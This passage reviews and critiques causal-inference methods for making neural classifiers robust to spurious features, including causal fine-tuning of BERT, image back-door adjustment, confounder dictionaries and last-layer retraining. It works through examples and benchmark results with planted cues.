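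The size of C is another difficulty. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the encoder more dimensions than there were content variables, it used the extra ones for style, since that increases entropy. Yu and colleagues give C a quarter as many dimensions as the hidden layer of BERT, the language model they use, which has no obvious connection to the number of content variables in a review.

Text may also violate the condition that variables be continuous. Daunhawer and colleagues tested image–caption pairs whose captions used one of five types of phrasing. Phrasing was private to the captions, so the encoder should have discarded it, but a classifier could still recover it from the encoding with 48–80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete.

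The most serious problem is that the theorem defines content as whatever the two views share, whether or not it causes the label. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered images of seven kinds of object and created views by taking small crops. Cropping doesn't change the background color, so the encoder captured that color perfectly (R² = 1.00). It learned essentially nothing about the object, and a classifier using its output identified the object 14% of the time, which is chance level. When the researchers also distorted the colors of the views, the classifier identified the object almost every time and the encoder no longer captured the background color.

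The frozen and fine-tuned models receive the same review as input, including the word "Amazon". If both represent the word, they share it, and the theorem assigns it to C. Daunhawer and colleagues likewise conclude that, without a limit on the encoding's size, this kind of training can encode any shared factor, even one affected by confounding.

On a more favorable reading, the association between "Amazon" and praise might differ between the views even though both contain the word. The fine-tuned model could have learned the association from the labels, whereas the frozen model was not trained on them. This is plausible, but the theorem concerns which information the views share, not how strongly each model associates it with a label.

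Yu and colleagues recognize part of the problem: the separation becomes uninformative if the two views don't differ in their spurious variation. When they tested this by replacing both views with the fine-tuned representation, the method performed about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. So the method uses the difference between the two models, but this doesn't show that C is free of spurious features. They also concede that such theorems are too restrictive to separate low-level from high-level features, so the modeler has to choose Φ by hand.

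### Where the shift enters

As before, stability requires p(u) and p(y | c, u) to stay fixed, and Mao and colleagues assume they do. The effects of U on Φ and of Φ on C may change.

Yu and colleagues' accounts of the shift differ. In a conference poster, *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues say that p(U) may change arbitrarily. If it did, p(y | do(x)) itself would change, as it did in the earlier binary example.

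The 2026 paper instead uses a more detailed graph, in which the regime σ acts only on a hidden style variable S₁. The arrows that matter are:

- σ → S₁ → R₁
- Φ → C → Y
- C → R₁
- U_S → R₁ and U_S → Φ
- U_Φ → Φ and U_Φ → Y

U_S and U_Φ are hidden. Yu and colleagues use this graph to explain why a version of their method that predicts from C and Φ without adjustment does badly under shift. They say that conditioning on Φ activates the path

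σ → S₁ → R₁ ← U_S → Φ ← U_Φ → Y.

The path has two colliders, R₁ and Φ, and conditioning on Φ opens it only at Φ. It stays closed at R₁ unless we also condition on R₁ or one of its descendants. Neither C nor Φ is a descendant of R₁, so the path remains blocked.

The same holds for every other path from σ to Y. Each one starts σ → S₁ → R₁, and R₁ has no outgoing arrows, so R₁ is a collider on every path. According to the graph, neither p(y | c, φ) nor p(y | c) changes across regimes. The unadjusted predictor would therefore be stable, and it would use more information than the adjusted one.

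In their appendix, Yu and colleagues describe the problem as conditioning on the whole input X. Conditioning on X fixes R₁ as well as Φ, which opens the path. That explains why ordinary fine-tuning is unstable, but the unadjusted version needs a different explanation because it uses only Φ and the learned C.

One possibility is that information from R₁ leaks through the learned C. At prediction time, the method computes its estimate of C from R₁, so the estimate is a descendant of the collider. If the estimate were an exact recoding of C, as the two-view theorem guarantees, conditioning on it would be the same as conditioning on C, and the path would stay closed. If the estimate also contains some information about S₁ or U_S, the path opens. The paper's explanation of the instability therefore requires its recovery theorem to fail, at least in part. Adjustment doesn't reliably fix such a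 leak either, because averaging over φ′ removes the influence of the new text's own Φ but not the influence of other information in the estimate of C.

The shift may instead act on Φ itself. Yu and colleagues exclude this in Appendix E by defining Φ as containing low-level building blocks that are universal across environments, while S₁ absorbs anything sensitive to the regime. They suggest that fine-tuning may pick up shortcuts only in a network's later layers, which would leave the early layers suitable for Φ. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they require Φ to capture "shift-sensitive cues", and they report that a classifier using Φ alone follows the planted cues almost perfectly. The planted strings are part of the text, so they enter the word embeddings from which the method computes Φ. Changing how the strings relate to the labels therefore also changes how Φ relates to the labels.

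The worked example uses a simpler account, which adds the arrow σ → Φ. Conditioning on Φ now opens σ → Φ ← U_Φ → Y, so the predictor with both features is unstable. Conditioning on C alone partly opens the same path, because C is an effect of Φ. The adjusted prediction remains stable as long as the distribution of U_Φ and the labeling mechanism don't change. But this account makes the recovery of C harder to justify, because Φ is now a shifting feature that both the frozen and the fine-tuned model can extract, and the two-view objective doesn't penalize the encoder for including it in C.

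## How neural networks approximate the adjustment

To compute Σ_φ′ p(y | c, φ′) p(φ′) for a photograph or a review, developers need a way to extract c and φ from the input, a network that gives the label's probability for any pair (c, φ′), and values of φ′ to average over. The values are easy to get, because every other input provides one. The network is harder to build, because it has to be accurate when c and φ′ come from different inputs. Its accuracy on these pairs depends largely on which pairs developers train it on.

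### Photographs: a representation and a bag of patches

Mao and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Turn each image into a representation R. For small images of digits, they train a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short, partly random code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. For photographs, they take a network that somebody has already trained on a large collection.
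2. Train a classifier with two inputs. One is R, and the other is a "bag" of small patches cut from an image x′. A few convolution layers process the patches, and two more layers combine the result with R to predict the class.
3. To classify a new image, draw 10 representations of it, combine each with 256 random training images x′, and average the 2,560 predictions.

Cutting an image into patches destroys its overall shape but keeps colors, textures and bits of background, so the patches serve as the low-level features. R has to contain the high-level factors, such as the shape of a bird, but it usually contains the background too, because an autoencoder needs the background to rebuild the image.

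Mao and colleagues argue that the classifier will not use R to detect the background, because the patches already show the background and R would add nothing. They also keep the classifier small, which should lead it to use the patches for low-level features and R for the rest.

That makes the intended division of labor plausible, but training doesn't enforce it. If both inputs come from the same image, the training loss is the same whether the classifier gets the background from R or from the other input. If it uses R, averaging over 256 other images won't remove the background's influence, because R stays fixed.

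Mao and colleagues found that accuracy under shift improved with more sampled images, and that it helped to use more samples than there are classes. They used 256 samples, which is fewer than the 1,000 classes in the dataset of sketches.

### Text: two copies of BERT

The text method of Yu and colleagues has more parts:

1. Make two copies of BERT. Keep one frozen and fine-tune the other on the labeled reviews in the ordinary way. The frozen copy gives the representation r₀ of a text, and the fine-tuned copy gives r₁.
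2. Learn a mapping from either representation to C by minimizing E‖p(c | r₀) − p(c | r₁)‖² − H(p(c | r₀)) − H(p(c | r₁)), where H is entropy.
3. Compute Φ from BERT's embedding layer, which holds one vector for each word or piece of a word. Divide the text into ten equal patches, average the vectors within each patch, then average the ten results.
4. Train a small network to predict the label from c and a Φ′ that belongs to another text in the same batch.
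5. To classify a new text, compute c from r₁, shuffle the Φ values within the test batch K times, average the K predictions and choose the more probable label. The developer chooses K, and Yu and colleagues compared values of 1, 5 and 20.

The frozen copy is needed only in training. The loss in step 2 has the same form as the two-view objective of von Kügelgen and colleagues, with entropy terms to stop the mapping from giving every text the same C. These terms must measure how much C varies across texts. If they measured the spread of p(c | r) for each text separately, the best solution would give every text the same flat distribution, which is the failure they are meant to prevent.

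Splitting the text into ten patches in step 3 may have no effect. Averaging each of ten equal-sized patches and then averaging the results gives the average over the whole text, so Φ is the mean of the text's embeddings unless the network first transforms each patch nonlinearly. That mean carries much the same information as a list of the words used, with almost nothing about their order. Both a string planted many times in a review and a sentiment word such as "terrible" would shift it.

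Step 5 departs from the formula by weighting each φ′ by its frequency in the test batch instead of its frequency in the population. In the worked example with binary C and Φ, the correct adjusted value for C = 1 is 0.75, the average of 0.87 (for Φ = 1) and 0.63 (for Φ = 0). If 90% of the test batch had Φ = 1, even a perfectly trained network would return 0.85. A text that arrived alone could only be paired with its own Φ, so its prediction would not be adjusted. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling from the training images. The problem may not show up in experiments with planted strings, where each string has the same overall frequency in training and test.

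### Which conditional does training fit?

The adjustment requires p(y | c, φ), the label's probability given both features of the same input. A network trained with the usual classification loss learns the conditional distribution of its training data, so what it learns depends on how c and φ′ are paired in that data.

If both come from the same input, the network learns the correct values, 0.87 and 0.63, and averaging them at prediction time gives the correct result, 0.75.

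Now suppose that Φ′ comes from another text chosen at random, while c stays paired with its label. Φ′ then carries no information about the label, so the network does best by ignoring it and learning p(y | c), which is 0.82 for C = 1. This prediction is the same for every Φ′, so averaging over Φ′ leaves it unchanged and the confounding remains.

Yu and colleagues use this second scheme in their pseudocode, which shuffles Φ within the batch before each update of the classifier. (With a batch of 32, a text gets its own Φ back about once in 32 times, which is too rare to make much difference.) If the released code follows the pseudocode, the trained network doesn't estimate the quantity in their theorem.

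A third option is to take φ′ from a different input with the same label. The network then learns a distribution proportional to p(y | c) p(φ′ | y). In the example, 77% of positive cases and 23% of negative cases have Φ = 1. For C = 1, the network's prediction is therefore 0.94 when Φ′ = 1 and 0.58 when Φ′ = 0, and the average is 0.76.

That is very close to the correct 0.75, but only by luck. The table gives the final prediction for C = 1 in this example and in two variations. One swaps the effects of C and U, and the other removes the effect of U and raises the base probability to 0.25.

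| Effects on the label | Correct value | Same input | Same label | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C adds 0.5, U adds 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| C adds 0.3, U adds 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| C adds 0.5, U adds nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Pairing by label moves the prediction toward 0.5 in all three cases, including the last row, where there is nothing to correct. How far the prediction moves depends on how well Φ predicts the label, rather than on how much of the association between C and the label is due to confounding.

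#### Two descriptions of one method

Mao and colleagues describe their pairing of R with the patches in two ways. In the section on the classifier's design, R and the patches come from the same image during training, but in the pseudocode and its explanation, the patches come from a random image of the same class.

The difference affects the argument as well as the numbers in the table. The argument that the classifier gains nothing by reading the background in R holds only for pairs from the same image. If x′ is a different photograph of a waterbird, its background is a second piece of evidence about the class. The first photograph's background is still informative, and the classifier can find it only in R.

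Suppose R contains both C and Φ, and the classifier uses everything available. With pairing by label, the averaged prediction for C = 1 is 0.81 if the image's own Φ is 1 and 0.59 if it is 0, a difference of 0.22. Without adjustment, the values are 0.87 and 0.63, a difference of 0.24. Pairing by label therefore leaves almost all of the dependence on the image's own low-level features in place.

#### What shuffled training might still do

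If the text classifier learned p(y | c), the full method should perform about as well as the simpler version that predicts from C alone. Yu and colleagues report no significant difference between the two when the planted cue agrees with the label 90%, 70% or 50% of the time (p-values of 0.19 to 0.28). But there were only five runs, and the full method had the higher average under more severe shifts, for which they report no tests. Averaging over several shuffles also reduced the variance of the results, so the trained network can't have ignored Φ′ entirely.

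Perhaps the shuffled features act as noise that makes the classifier less sensitive to low-level cues, but they could also have the opposite effect. Yu and colleagues say they train everything end to end, in which case the classifier's errors also shape C. With Φ from the same text, the classifier could get a planted cue from Φ, so training would be less likely to put it in C. With a shuffled Φ′, any cue that helps predict the label has to come from C.

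The version without adjustment uses c and Φ from the same text, and it did much worse than the full method. The two versions differ in how they are trained as well as in whether they average, so the gap may not come from the averaging alone and is limited evidence for the formula. A more direct test would be to train on features from the same text and shuffle only at prediction time.

*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also trains on recombined features. Its system predicts sentiment from the words, sound and picture of video clips. It splits its internal features into a "causal" and a "shortcut" part, adds the shortcut part of another clip in the batch to the causal part of the current one, and learns to predict the current clip's label from the sum. As with shuffled text features, this trains the network to ignore the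 shortcut part taken from the other clip. That is sensible if the causal part is already free of confounding, because p(y | c) is then the right answer, but it does not remove confounding that remains in the causal part.

### When the combinations never occur

Even with the right pairing, the data must contain the combinations that the formula averages over, a requirement called *overlap*. In the worked example, C equals Φ 80% of the time, so among 5,000 training cases with C = 1, about 1,000 have Φ = 0. If C equaled Φ 99% of the time, only about 50 would have Φ = 0, and the adjustment would still give them half the weight.

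If C is a function of Φ, some combinations of the two never occur in the data. Suppose C and Φ are always equal, and the label is positive in 87% of cases where both are 1. There are no cases with C = 1 and Φ = 0, so the label's rate for that combination can't be estimated, and the adjusted value could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.94.

A network will still make a prediction for the missing combination. For example, a logistic regression might have one weight for C and one for Φ. Since the two features are always equal, the data determine only the sum of the weights. The averaged prediction for C = 1 is 0.87 if C has all the weight, 0.50 if Φ has all of it, and 0.69 if they share it equally. All three versions fit the training data equally well, so the result depends on details such as which feature the network learns first or how training penalizes large weights.

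Mao and colleagues are in this position because they assume that the low-level signals W determine the high-level factors Z. They therefore add a selective-prediction assumption, which is that the network agrees with the true labeler even on combinations that never occur. Good accuracy on ordinary photographs can't confirm this, because the assumption is about how the network extrapolates.

Researchers could test part of it with edited images, however, by keeping x′ fixed, replacing only the background in the image that R comes from, and checking whether the prediction changes. If it does, the classifier is using background information from R.

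For text, averaging the embeddings helps with overlap because it discards information about word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" have almost the same Φ but express opposite opinions, so Φ doesn't fully determine C. But the formula also requires predictions for combinations such as a very positive opinion with the average embedding of a very negative review, and few reviews come close to that. The more of the opinion Φ captures, the more the result depends on extrapolation.

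### Dictionaries of confounders

Sampling hundreds of inputs for every prediction can be slow. Another common approach is to learn a short list of vectors, called a *confounder dictionary*, whose entries represent the possible values of the hidden confounder. The prediction is then the back-door adjustment Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z), where z ranges over the dictionary's entries.

A further shortcut avoids running the classifier once per entry. A classifier usually computes a score f_y(x, z) for each class y and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose we replace the ordinary average over entries with a geometric one:

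∏_z p(y | x, z)^p(z) ∝ exp(Σ_z p(z) f_y(x, z)).

We can drop the softmax denominators and write ∝ because they're the same for every class. Rescaling the values to sum to one across classes gives the *normalized weighted geometric mean*, which is the softmax of the average scores. If the scores are also linear in z, we can average the dictionary entries first and run the classifier just once.

The geometric mean only approximates the arithmetic mean in the adjustment formula. For predictions of 0.87 and 0.63 with equal weights, it gives 0.77 instead of 0.75, a small error. For 0.99 and 0.50, it gives 0.91 instead of about 0.75. The approximation is worst when the confounder changes the prediction a lot, which is also when adjustment matters most.

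If a two-class model's score is the sum of one part that depends on x and another that depends on z, averaging can't change how the model ranks the inputs, as in Landeiro and Culotta's logistic regression. Any improvement in the ranking must then come from what the classifier learned while the dictionary was present.

#### Skin lesions

*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a dictionary to magnified photographs of skin lesions. Datasets of these photographs contain artifacts of how clinics take them, and a network can mistake an artifact for a sign of disease.

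Their system has two encoders. One produces features Z_C, meant to describe the disease, and the other produces Z_S, meant to describe the artifacts. A penalty on the estimated mutual information between Z_C and Z_S pushes them toward independence. The system then summarizes the Z_S features in a dictionary of 50 "spurious prototypes". To diagnose an image, it combines Z_C with each prototype in turn and averages the 50 predictions.

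Jia and colleagues call this normalized weighted geometric mean pooling, but their formula takes an ordinary average of the probabilities after the softmax. The ordinary average is better for this purpose, since 50 passes through a small network take little compute. The weights are more questionable, because each prototype counts equally whether it represents an artifact found in half the images or in a handful. If a dictionary for the worked example had three entries for Φ = 1 and one for Φ = 0, equal weights would give 0.81 instead of 0.75.

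The training objective, which compares the averaged prediction with the true diagnosis, raises the same issue as shuffling. The dictionary is the same for all images, so the averaged prediction depends on an image only through Z_C. A flexible enough network therefore minimizes the loss by learning p(y | Z_C), whatever the dictionary contains.

If Z_C and Z_S are independent, this is no loss, because p(y | Z_C) then equals the adjusted prediction, but the adjustment is also redundant. People worry about shortcuts because disease and artifacts can be associated in the data, and when they are, two independent sets of features can't describe both fully. For example, if doctors draw ink marks mostly around suspicious lesions, then either the features leave out some of the information about disease or ink, or they aren't independent.

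The averaging step seemed to help. On HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 images, removing it lowered balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) from 80.5% to 77.0%. Removing the independence penalty lowered it further, to 75.2%, and an ordinary network reached 73.5%. But the test images come from the same collection as the training images. Without a shift, removing confounding should normally lower accuracy somewhat, because the shortcuts still work. The seven-point gain over ordinary training therefore probably comes from something else, such as reduced overfitting.

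#### Are the entries confounders?

A dictionary entry deserves the name if it stands for something that influences both the image and the label. Jia and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence, all of it indirect:

- The estimated mutual information between Z_C and Z_S is low, at 0.07 on HAM10000 compared with 0.35 without the penalty. This suggests that the two encoders capture different things, but not which one captures the artifacts.
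- The disease prototypes are "pure", meaning that each one mostly matches images of a single class. An artifact that appeared with only one disease would pass this test too.
- The images are spread over many of the 50 spurious prototypes. Any varied set of features could produce this.
- Heatmaps for selected images show the network attending to the lesion and not to visible artifacts. This is the most relevant evidence, though it covers only a few examples.

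Images labeled for hairs, rulers and ink marks would provide more convincing evidence. Researchers could check whether particular entries correlate with particular artifacts, and whether adding an artifact to an image changes Z_S but not Z_C.

The video system of Jiang and colleagues has a more basic problem. They describe its shortcut features as "empirical proxies" for the unobserved confounder, but they also train those features to carry no information about the label, using a penalty that pushes predictions made from them toward a uniform distribution. One of their examples of a shortcut is the word "Also", which appears mostly in positive training clips. A feature that recorded this word would predict the label, so the penalty discourages the system from including it among the shortcut features, where it belongs.

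#### Clusters as confounders

Clustering is another way to infer the confounder's values. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it for language models that recommend products. *Direct preference optimization* trains a model on pairs of outputs to favor the preferred one, such as an item a user clicked over one the user ignored. The hidden confounder is the environment in which people made their choices. During COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together, and a model could wrongly predict that people who want one want the other.

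For each batch, the method clusters the model's hidden states and gives every example a probability of belonging to each cluster, based on its distance from the cluster's center. It uses the average of these probabilities over the batch as p(z) in the back-door sum. The training objective is the usual preference loss plus a penalty for differences in the model's outputs between clusters.

Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of 17% across four metrics under four kinds of shift, so the penalty may well be useful, but this doesn't show that the clusters are environments. Hidden states also reflect what a user likes. If one cluster consisted of runners, it would make sense to recommend different products to them, and penalizing differences between clusters would then suppress real preferences. The method also computes the clusters from the input, so they fail the back-door criterion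 for the same reason that a gender guessed from someone's tweets does.

### Intervening on a network's activations

These methods rely on guesses about which features are causal, partly because researchers can't change the opinion in a review without changing its words. Inside a neural network, however, they can set one internal variable and leave the others unchanged.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use this to predict whether a language model's answers will be correct. In one task, the model must decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The researchers start from a simple algorithm for the task and look for its variables in the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. To test a candidate location, they copy its values from a run on one prompt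 into a run on another. If the location holds the variable, the answer should change as the algorithm implies.

Once they have found a variable V, they check whether the model still uses it on new prompts. They copy V from the new prompt into runs on several old prompts that the model answered correctly, and measure how reliably V produces the expected answers. Writing B for everything else in the activations, they estimate

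P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

This looks just like the adjustment formula, with V as the high-level variable and B as the background to average over. But here the researchers set V and B independently, so there is no hidden confounding between them to adjust for. The model also computes the answer for each combination of V and B, so none has to be guessed, although spliced activations may be unlike anything the model normally produces.

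Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. On the price task, a classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt scored 0.96 on familiar prompts but 0.63 when the prompts used a different currency symbol. The intervention method fell from 0.91 to 0.86. It was the best method in eight of ten shifted settings.

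The method needs a good account of how the model solves the task. On familiar prompts from a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, where the researchers knew little more than the format, it predicted correctness slightly less well than the model's confidence did. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of correctness, perhaps because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

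The Y in this formula is also the model's output, not the label. Searching a sentiment classifier's activations could therefore show that the word "Amazon" causes its predictions, but not whether it should. Huang and colleagues can connect internal causes to correct answers because they chose tasks in which known variables fully determine the right answer, and changed only details that shouldn't affect it, such as the currency symbol. Nobody has a comparable rule for determining the correct label of a review when there is a hidden confounder.

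## Experiments with planted cues

Nobody knows the true confounder in a collection of real reviews, so it's hard to tell whether a method has dealt with it. Experimenters therefore add an artificial cue to the data and choose how often it agrees with the label. They train a model on data where the cue predicts the label well, weaken or reverse the link in the test data, and measure how far the score falls. A predictor that ignored the cue would score about the same at every setting.

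### Suffixes on "the" and "and"

Yu and colleagues built two benchmarks of this kind. In one, they added a meaningless suffix to the words "the" and "and". Negative reviews got the suffix "xxxx" 90% of the time and "yyyy" 10% of the time, and positive reviews got the reverse. They ran this separately on Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the test data, the suffix agreed with the label 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the time. At 50% the suffix carries no information, and at 10% a model that relied only on the suffix would be wrong 90% of the time.

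They sampled 5,000 reviews per class for training and 2,000 per class for testing, and set aside a fifth of the training reviews to choose the best version of each model. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds, drawing a new training set for each seed but keeping the same test set. The reviews they set aside carry the same 90% cue as the other training reviews, so choosing on them slightly favors models that use the cue.

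The scores are F1. With two classes of equal size, random guessing would score about 50.

### What is the label in the data-source benchmark?

The other benchmark is meant to mimic the Amazon and Yelp example. Under the written rules, an Amazon review gets the planted string "amazon.xxx" 90% of the time, and a Yelp review gets "yelp.yyy" 90% of the time. Yu and colleagues describe the task as sentiment analysis, but their rule for Yelp reviews has "label 1" in brackets next to it, as if the label were the website.

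A classifier that used only the low-level features Φ scored 89.8 when the stated link was 90% and 12.6 when it was 10%, so the string tracks the label. If the label were sentiment and the string were chosen by website, with each website supplying as many positive reviews as negative ones, the string would agree with the sentiment half the time at every setting, and the benchmark would have no spurious link to break.

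That leaves three possibilities: the label records which website the review came from, nearly all the Amazon reviews have one sentiment and nearly all the Yelp reviews the other, or the experimenters chose the planted string by sentiment, as in the stop-word benchmark. In the first two cases, ordinary words like "burger" and "battery" would also predict the label, and that link would never shift. The high-level variable C could then do well by capturing the topic instead of the opinion. The scores still measure how much a model relies on the planted string, but we can't be sure what else it uses.

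### Results on the data-source benchmark

The table gives average F1 scores. SWA and WISE do not use a causal graph. SWA (stochastic weight averaging) averages a network's weights from several points during training, and WISE averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks.

| Method | String agrees 90% | 50% | 10% | Estimated accuracy when the string is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
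| Linear classifier on frozen BERT | 87.8 | 51.5 | 15.3 | 6% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 31% |
| SWA | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 | 42% |
| WISE | 91.3 | 61.8 | 31.8 | 24% |
| Full causal method | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 | 44% |
| C alone | 91.1 | 66.8 | 42.3 | 36% |
| C with Φ, unadjusted | 90.0 | 52.7 | 15.1 | 6% |
| Φ alone | 89.8 | 51.2 | 12.6 | 3% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. F1 should be close to accuracy here, so each score is roughly a weighted average of the accuracy on reviews whose string agrees with the label and the accuracy on reviews whose string doesn't. The scores at 90% and 10% are enough to estimate both accuracies, and these estimates reproduce the scores in between to within about 0.3 points.

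At the most severe shift, the full method beats standard fine-tuning by 11 points, but its score of 49.2 is about what coin flips would achieve. When the string is misleading, the full method still gets the label wrong more often than not. Its score falls by 41 points between the mildest and most severe settings, whereas in theory the predictor should not change at all.

At 90%, the full method is slightly worse than standard fine-tuning, and Yu and colleagues find this difference significant in a paired t-test over the five runs. Some loss is expected when the shortcut still works. They also describe the method as significantly better at 70% and 50%, but the p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05 only at 50%; at 70% it is 0.092.

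### How much comes from the adjustment?

The most natural comparison is with the version that predicts from C alone, because it leaves out Φ and the averaging. At the 10% setting, C alone gains 4.5 points over standard fine-tuning on the data-source benchmark, compared with 11.4 for the full method. On the stop-word benchmark, it gains 4.1 of the full method's 7.1 points with Amazon reviews and 8.5 of 9.2 with Yelp reviews, so nearly all of the gain on Yelp comes without the adjustment.

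The paired tests showed no significant difference between the full method and C alone, but they didn't cover the 10% setting, where the seven-point difference on the data-source benchmark may well be real. Even if it is, it wouldn't show the effect of averaging alone, because the full method also trains its classifier with shuffled features.

The contrast is larger for the version that uses C and Φ without adjustment, which scores 15.1 on the data-source benchmark at the 10% setting, barely above Φ alone. The classifier seems to have relied on the planted string in Φ instead of C. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that predicting under do(x) helps. The stop-word results are less striking, with the unadjusted version scoring 51.1 on Yelp and 48.0 on Amazon, close to standard fine-tuning, which scores about 49 on both. Perhaps the cue is stronger in the data-source benchmark, since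 the example review for that benchmark has the planted string three times after each "the".

These results show that giving a classifier easy access to a planted cue can be disastrous. That is a good reason not to give the classifier Φ in the ordinary way, but leaving Φ out also avoids the problem.

#### The two views of the text

The full method lost its advantage over standard fine-tuning when Yu and colleagues gave it two fine-tuned views of each text instead of one frozen and one fine-tuned. That version seems to have kept the shuffled features and the averaging. If so, averaging helps little without the frozen copy, and much of the method's advantage comes from comparing the frozen and fine-tuned networks.

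The reason the comparison helps is less clear. Under the two-view theorem, C contains the planted string if both networks represent it. The frozen copy clearly does, since a linear classifier on frozen BERT scores only 15.3 at the 10% setting. The version that uses C alone gets only about 36% of reviews right when the string is misleading, which suggests that some information about the string ends up in C.

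One possible explanation is that requiring C to look similar in the frozen copy and the fine-tuned network limits how far fine-tuning can reshape the representation around the planted string. The method would then resemble weight averaging, which also discourages extreme solutions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

#### Taking Φ from other layers

Yu and colleagues also tried taking Φ from later layers of BERT instead of the embedding layer. These are the scores on the data-source benchmark, averaged over three seeds.

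| Source of Φ | String agrees 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 89.9 | 69.8 | 49.4 |
| 1st layer | 91.1 | 68.8 | 45.4 |
| 5th layer | 90.7 | 69.9 | 48.1 |
| 10th layer | 91.2 | 67.9 | 44.2 |
| Last layer | 91.6 | 68.7 | 46.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.2 | 64.7 | 38.0 |

The embedding layer is best at 10%, but the scores don't fall steadily with depth, and every choice of layer beats standard fine-tuning by at least six points. The last layer's features are supposed to summarize the whole review, so they should overlap heavily with C, which leaves the adjustment formula few valid combinations to average over. The method still works almost as well with these features. The choice of Φ therefore isn't critical in practice. This also suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on Φ playing the role that the causal graph gives it.

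### Weight averaging, more data and stronger cues

SWA is the competitor that most weakens the case for the causal method. On the data-source benchmark, it is 1.8 points behind at the 10% setting and effectively tied at 70% (80.34 and 80.32). Paired tests give p-values of 0.97 at 70% and 0.62 at 50%. On the stop-word benchmark with Yelp reviews, SWA scores higher at the 10% setting, with 62.9 against 58.4. It needs no second copy of the network, choice of Φ or causal assumptions, so a developer who wants protection against this kind of cue could reasonably try it first.

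WISE did worse than standard fine-tuning on the data-source benchmark. But Yu and colleagues used its default setting, which averages the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally, and they suggest that the method may be sensitive to this choice.

Collecting more reviews is another alternative to the causal method, since standard fine-tuning catches up at about 7,000 examples per class, only 40% more than in the main experiments. Yu and colleagues reasonably add that a stronger cue might require more data to close the gap. In separate runs on the Amazon reviews, they doubled and tripled the number of planted suffixes, and the causal method stayed ahead of standard fine-tuning at each level. So its advantage holds at more than one cue strength, but seems limited to fairly small datasets.

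### Colored digits and birds

Mao and colleagues had run similar tests on images in 2022. One uses handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with ten classes. The color reliably predicts the digit in training but not at test.

The other uses *Waterbirds*, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set of 4,795 images, only 240 show a bird on the "wrong" background, and the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background has just 56 images. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the combination it classifies least accurately.

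Mao and colleagues included an ablation that classifies each image in a single pass instead of averaging over 2,560 combinations, with everything else unchanged. This separates the benefit of the averaging from the benefit of the rest of the method.

| Test | Ordinary training | Single pass | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, color as in training | 99.5% | 97.4% | 82.9% |
| Digits, color shifted | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
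| Waterbirds, background as in training | 97.3% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% |

On the shifted digits, about 30 of the 43 points gained come before any averaging. On Waterbirds, 20 of the 26 points do. So in both tests, roughly three-quarters of the improvement comes from the design and training of the network. That includes the representation, the small classifier and the extra input of image patches, and the ablation doesn't show which of these matters most. Pairing a representation with patches from another image of the same class, as the pseudocode does, may also act as data augmentation.

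Averaging adds 13 points on the digits and 6 on Waterbirds. This is better evidence for the adjustment step than the text experiments provide, because the trained network stays the same and only the prediction procedure changes. On the digits, averaging also lowers the result by 14 points when the color link still holds, as one would expect of a prediction that can't use color. The published figures don't include the spread across repeated runs, so it's hard to judge how stable the smaller differences are.

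These were strong results at the time. On the digits, the best competing method reached 29.6% after the shift. On Waterbirds, Mao and colleagues compare their method with *Group DRO*, which trains on group labels and concentrates on the group with the highest current loss. They list Group DRO at 76.9%, just below their own method, which needs no background labels.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed a much simpler remedy in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its final layer with a logistic regression on the network's existing features, fitted to a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

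Kirichenko and colleagues had first checked whether the network could recognize birds without the background's help. A network trained on data where the background always matched the bird had an accuracy of only 38.4% on its worst group. When they showed it the same birds on a plain gray background, its accuracy was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on gray backgrounds from the start. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its final layer was giving too much weight to the background.

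The same was true in a more extreme test, where they stacked two small pictures and made the upper one a simple digit that always matched the label in training. The network relied so heavily on the digit that its worst-group accuracy was 0%. In two of the three versions of the test, a logistic regression could still accurately recover the content of the lower picture from the network's features. It was less accurate when the lower picture was a color photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit.

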